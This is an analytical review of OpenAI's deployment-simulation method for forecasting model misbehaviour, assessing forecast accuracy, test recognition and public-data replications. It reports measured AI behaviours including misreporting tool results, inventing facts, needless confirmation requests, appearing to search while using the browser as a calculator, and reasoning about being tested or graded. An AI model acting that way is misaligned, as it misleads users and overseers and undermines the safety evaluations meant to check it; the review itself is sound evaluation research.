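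OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) correctly calls its GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the forecasts in its main results date from after the release. The team filed its first forecasts in a public registry on March 6, 2026, which it describes as before the launch. After the launch, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, which it then froze and used for the main results. The risk of bias is small because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. However, a developer deciding whether to launch would have had only the first set of forecasts.

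### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues counted 13 cases in which a category covered by both the simulation and the difficult prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

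Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were in the extremism category. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prediction each time was no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but its score of 12 correct cases to seven makes this look more certain than it is.

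Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | simulation |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | simulation |
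| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | simulation |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | persistence |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | persistence |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | persistence |

The simulation was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results than GPT-5.2 (about three times as often). In the last row, the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the persistence forecast was too low by a factor of about three.

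Overall, the simulation did not beat persistence (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecaster can't know before launch which categories will change that much, but can see where the simulation predicts a large change. On the published rates, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it beat persistence in only four of them.

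Two other figures make the forecasts look better than they are. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median of about 1.5 for both the simulation and persistence. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate highly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 with the simulation and 0.87 with persistence.

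The overall result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The researchers chose a rule that measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and its real share of replies turns out to be k, the forecast's loss is

$$-\bigl[k \ln p + (1-k)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

Being wrong by a given factor adds more to the total error when the behaviour is common, so inventing facts, misreporting tool results and the calculator trick make up most of it. Leaving out invented facts would put the simulation ahead on average, while leaving out misreported tool results would put it much further behind.

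A copying error shows the same sensitivity. The team first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made persistence look worse. With this error, the p-value was 0.20.

The simulation gave better rate estimates than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Here too the researchers had fixed an error after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts from March 6 beat neither method by a statistically significant margin.

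### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer one set of conversations from GPT-5.2 users and another from its own users. Changes in the conversations explained any difference between the two simulated rates. If the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations still differed from its real rate, that was because the simulation didn't match the real product.

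The largest errors arose because the simulated replies did not match those of the real product. Without this mismatch, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the mismatch came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but this needs to be confirmed on a new release.

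A forecaster can also reduce this kind of error by simulating the current release as well as the next one. For harassment, the forecast for the next release was 36.5, far below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave only 37.6, so the simulations were underestimating both models' rates. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. The correction doesn't always help. For non-violent crime, it would have changed the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, when the actual rate was 11.4.

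Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week without a new release. In the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Some of this variation probably came from updates to the system prompt. A forecaster should therefore use the most recent conversations available, and shouldn't expect errors smaller than the rate's ordinary week-to-week variation.

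Rare behaviour is harder to forecast. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it does not show how users would respond or what the model would do next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

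The automatic search for new misbehaviour has had one success so far. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that a search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before launch. The trick was fairly common and they already knew about it when they ran the test, so this result is weak evidence that the search would find something rarer or better hidden.

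### When the model uses tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model has to edit files or search the web. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, and the files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees.

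Researchers measured realism by asking GPT-5.4 to tell a real session from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the sessions the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the sessions looked realistic to one AI judge, not that forecasts based on them are accurate.

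### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such estimates, including for GPT-5.5, but scoring them has proved difficult. By July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison between its GPT-5.5 forecasts and the model's real rates infeasible, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future.

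OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and GPT-5.5. OpenAI forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall, with two statistically significant changes. Prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

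The same system card gives a median error factor of 1.2 for the improved simulation. This figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, so it measures how well the simulation matches the product. A forecast for a new model must also account for changes in what users ask.

OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, where it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, noting that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

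### Do models recognise the simulation as a test?

A forecast can fail because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation was a test. They also checked the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safety, and for any thoughts about how someone would check or grade its work.

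| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for secretly pursuing other goals | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
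| AIME (mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

On all three measures, the simulation was far closer to real use than the ordinary safety tests were. The model identified tests mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or people trying out the model.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2 classified almost every AIME question as a test, but its reasoning mentioned checks or grading on only 1.5% of them. Reasoning about being tested is most problematic in the safety tests, where it was common and the monitors more often judged that it had affected the model's decisions.

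A forced choice between two labelled options also looks like an exam question, so a model would probably recognise most preference questionnaires as tests. The study didn't include any preference questionnaires. If recognising a test changes a model's answers, that is another reason to measure preferences through ordinary requests.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use the public WildChat dataset, which has a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

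In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models once by their rates on WildChat and once by their rates in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, so public conversations reveal some real differences between models. But 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones, which is too wide a range for many decisions.

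The errors were much larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. WildChat contains few such conversations, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' test, the average error factor for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, although that difference could be due to chance.

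Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two tests' rankings of these 11 models correlated at 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that both tests may mostly measure general quality. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since many WildChat conversations are short and routine.

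### How to test a forecast of preferences

OpenAI has used deployment simulation to forecast how often a model misbehaves, but not how it ranks its options. OpenAI says the technique could estimate any property of a model in use, so it could naturally be extended to product choices. For example, one could replay conversations in which users ask for a database and count how often the new model recommends each one. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, a sample of 200,000 would provide about 200 recommendations, enough to estimate a 50% share to within about 7 percentage points.

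A proper trial could follow the GPT-5.4 study's procedure, with forecasts and a scoring rule that nobody can change after seeing the results. The organisers would first define the next release, for instance as the next Opus model Anthropic offers through its API, at default settings. They would then write the questions and keep them private so the developer couldn't train the model on them. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the file in advance to prove later that they hadn't altered the questions.

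Forecasters could make several kinds of prediction about the new model:

| Prediction | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading choice | PostgreSQL remains the most frequent database pick: 85% | Brier score |
| Single choice | The model picks a debugging task over writing a poem: 70% | Brier score |
| Rate | Custom code makes up 24% of picks | size of the error |
| Whole ranking | An order for 60 tasks | rank correlation with the measured order |

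All forecasters would submit a first set of forecasts before the release, using only earlier models. Those with access to the new model would then ask it a fixed number of questions and forecast its answers to the rest. Comparing the two sets would show how much early access helps. The entries should also include three baselines that a useful forecast should beat: no change from the last release, a continued trend, and the average for the model family.

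AI models could also submit forecasts, but only before the release. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict missing benchmark scores, its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. Some of this difference may have come from published results that GPT-5.5 had memorised.

On launch day, the organisers would test both releases under the same conditions, and the old one twice. If the old release's two rankings correlate at only 0.85, a forecast that correlates at 0.85 with the new release's ranking is about as good as anyone could expect.

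In the Claude Code example, the rule based on each leader's share beat a flat 70% forecast by 0.06 on the Brier score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the trial would need about 90 independent categories, not 19. The categories should also come from several releases. A single decision by the developer, such as rewarding simpler programs, could change many categories at once, so 90 categories from one release might provide much less evidence than 90 independent ones.

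The organisers should also decide in advance how to judge forecasts of change. A vendor worried about losing its place, or a developer deciding whether to delay a launch, can rely only on the prediction, so the trial should report what share of predicted changes happen.
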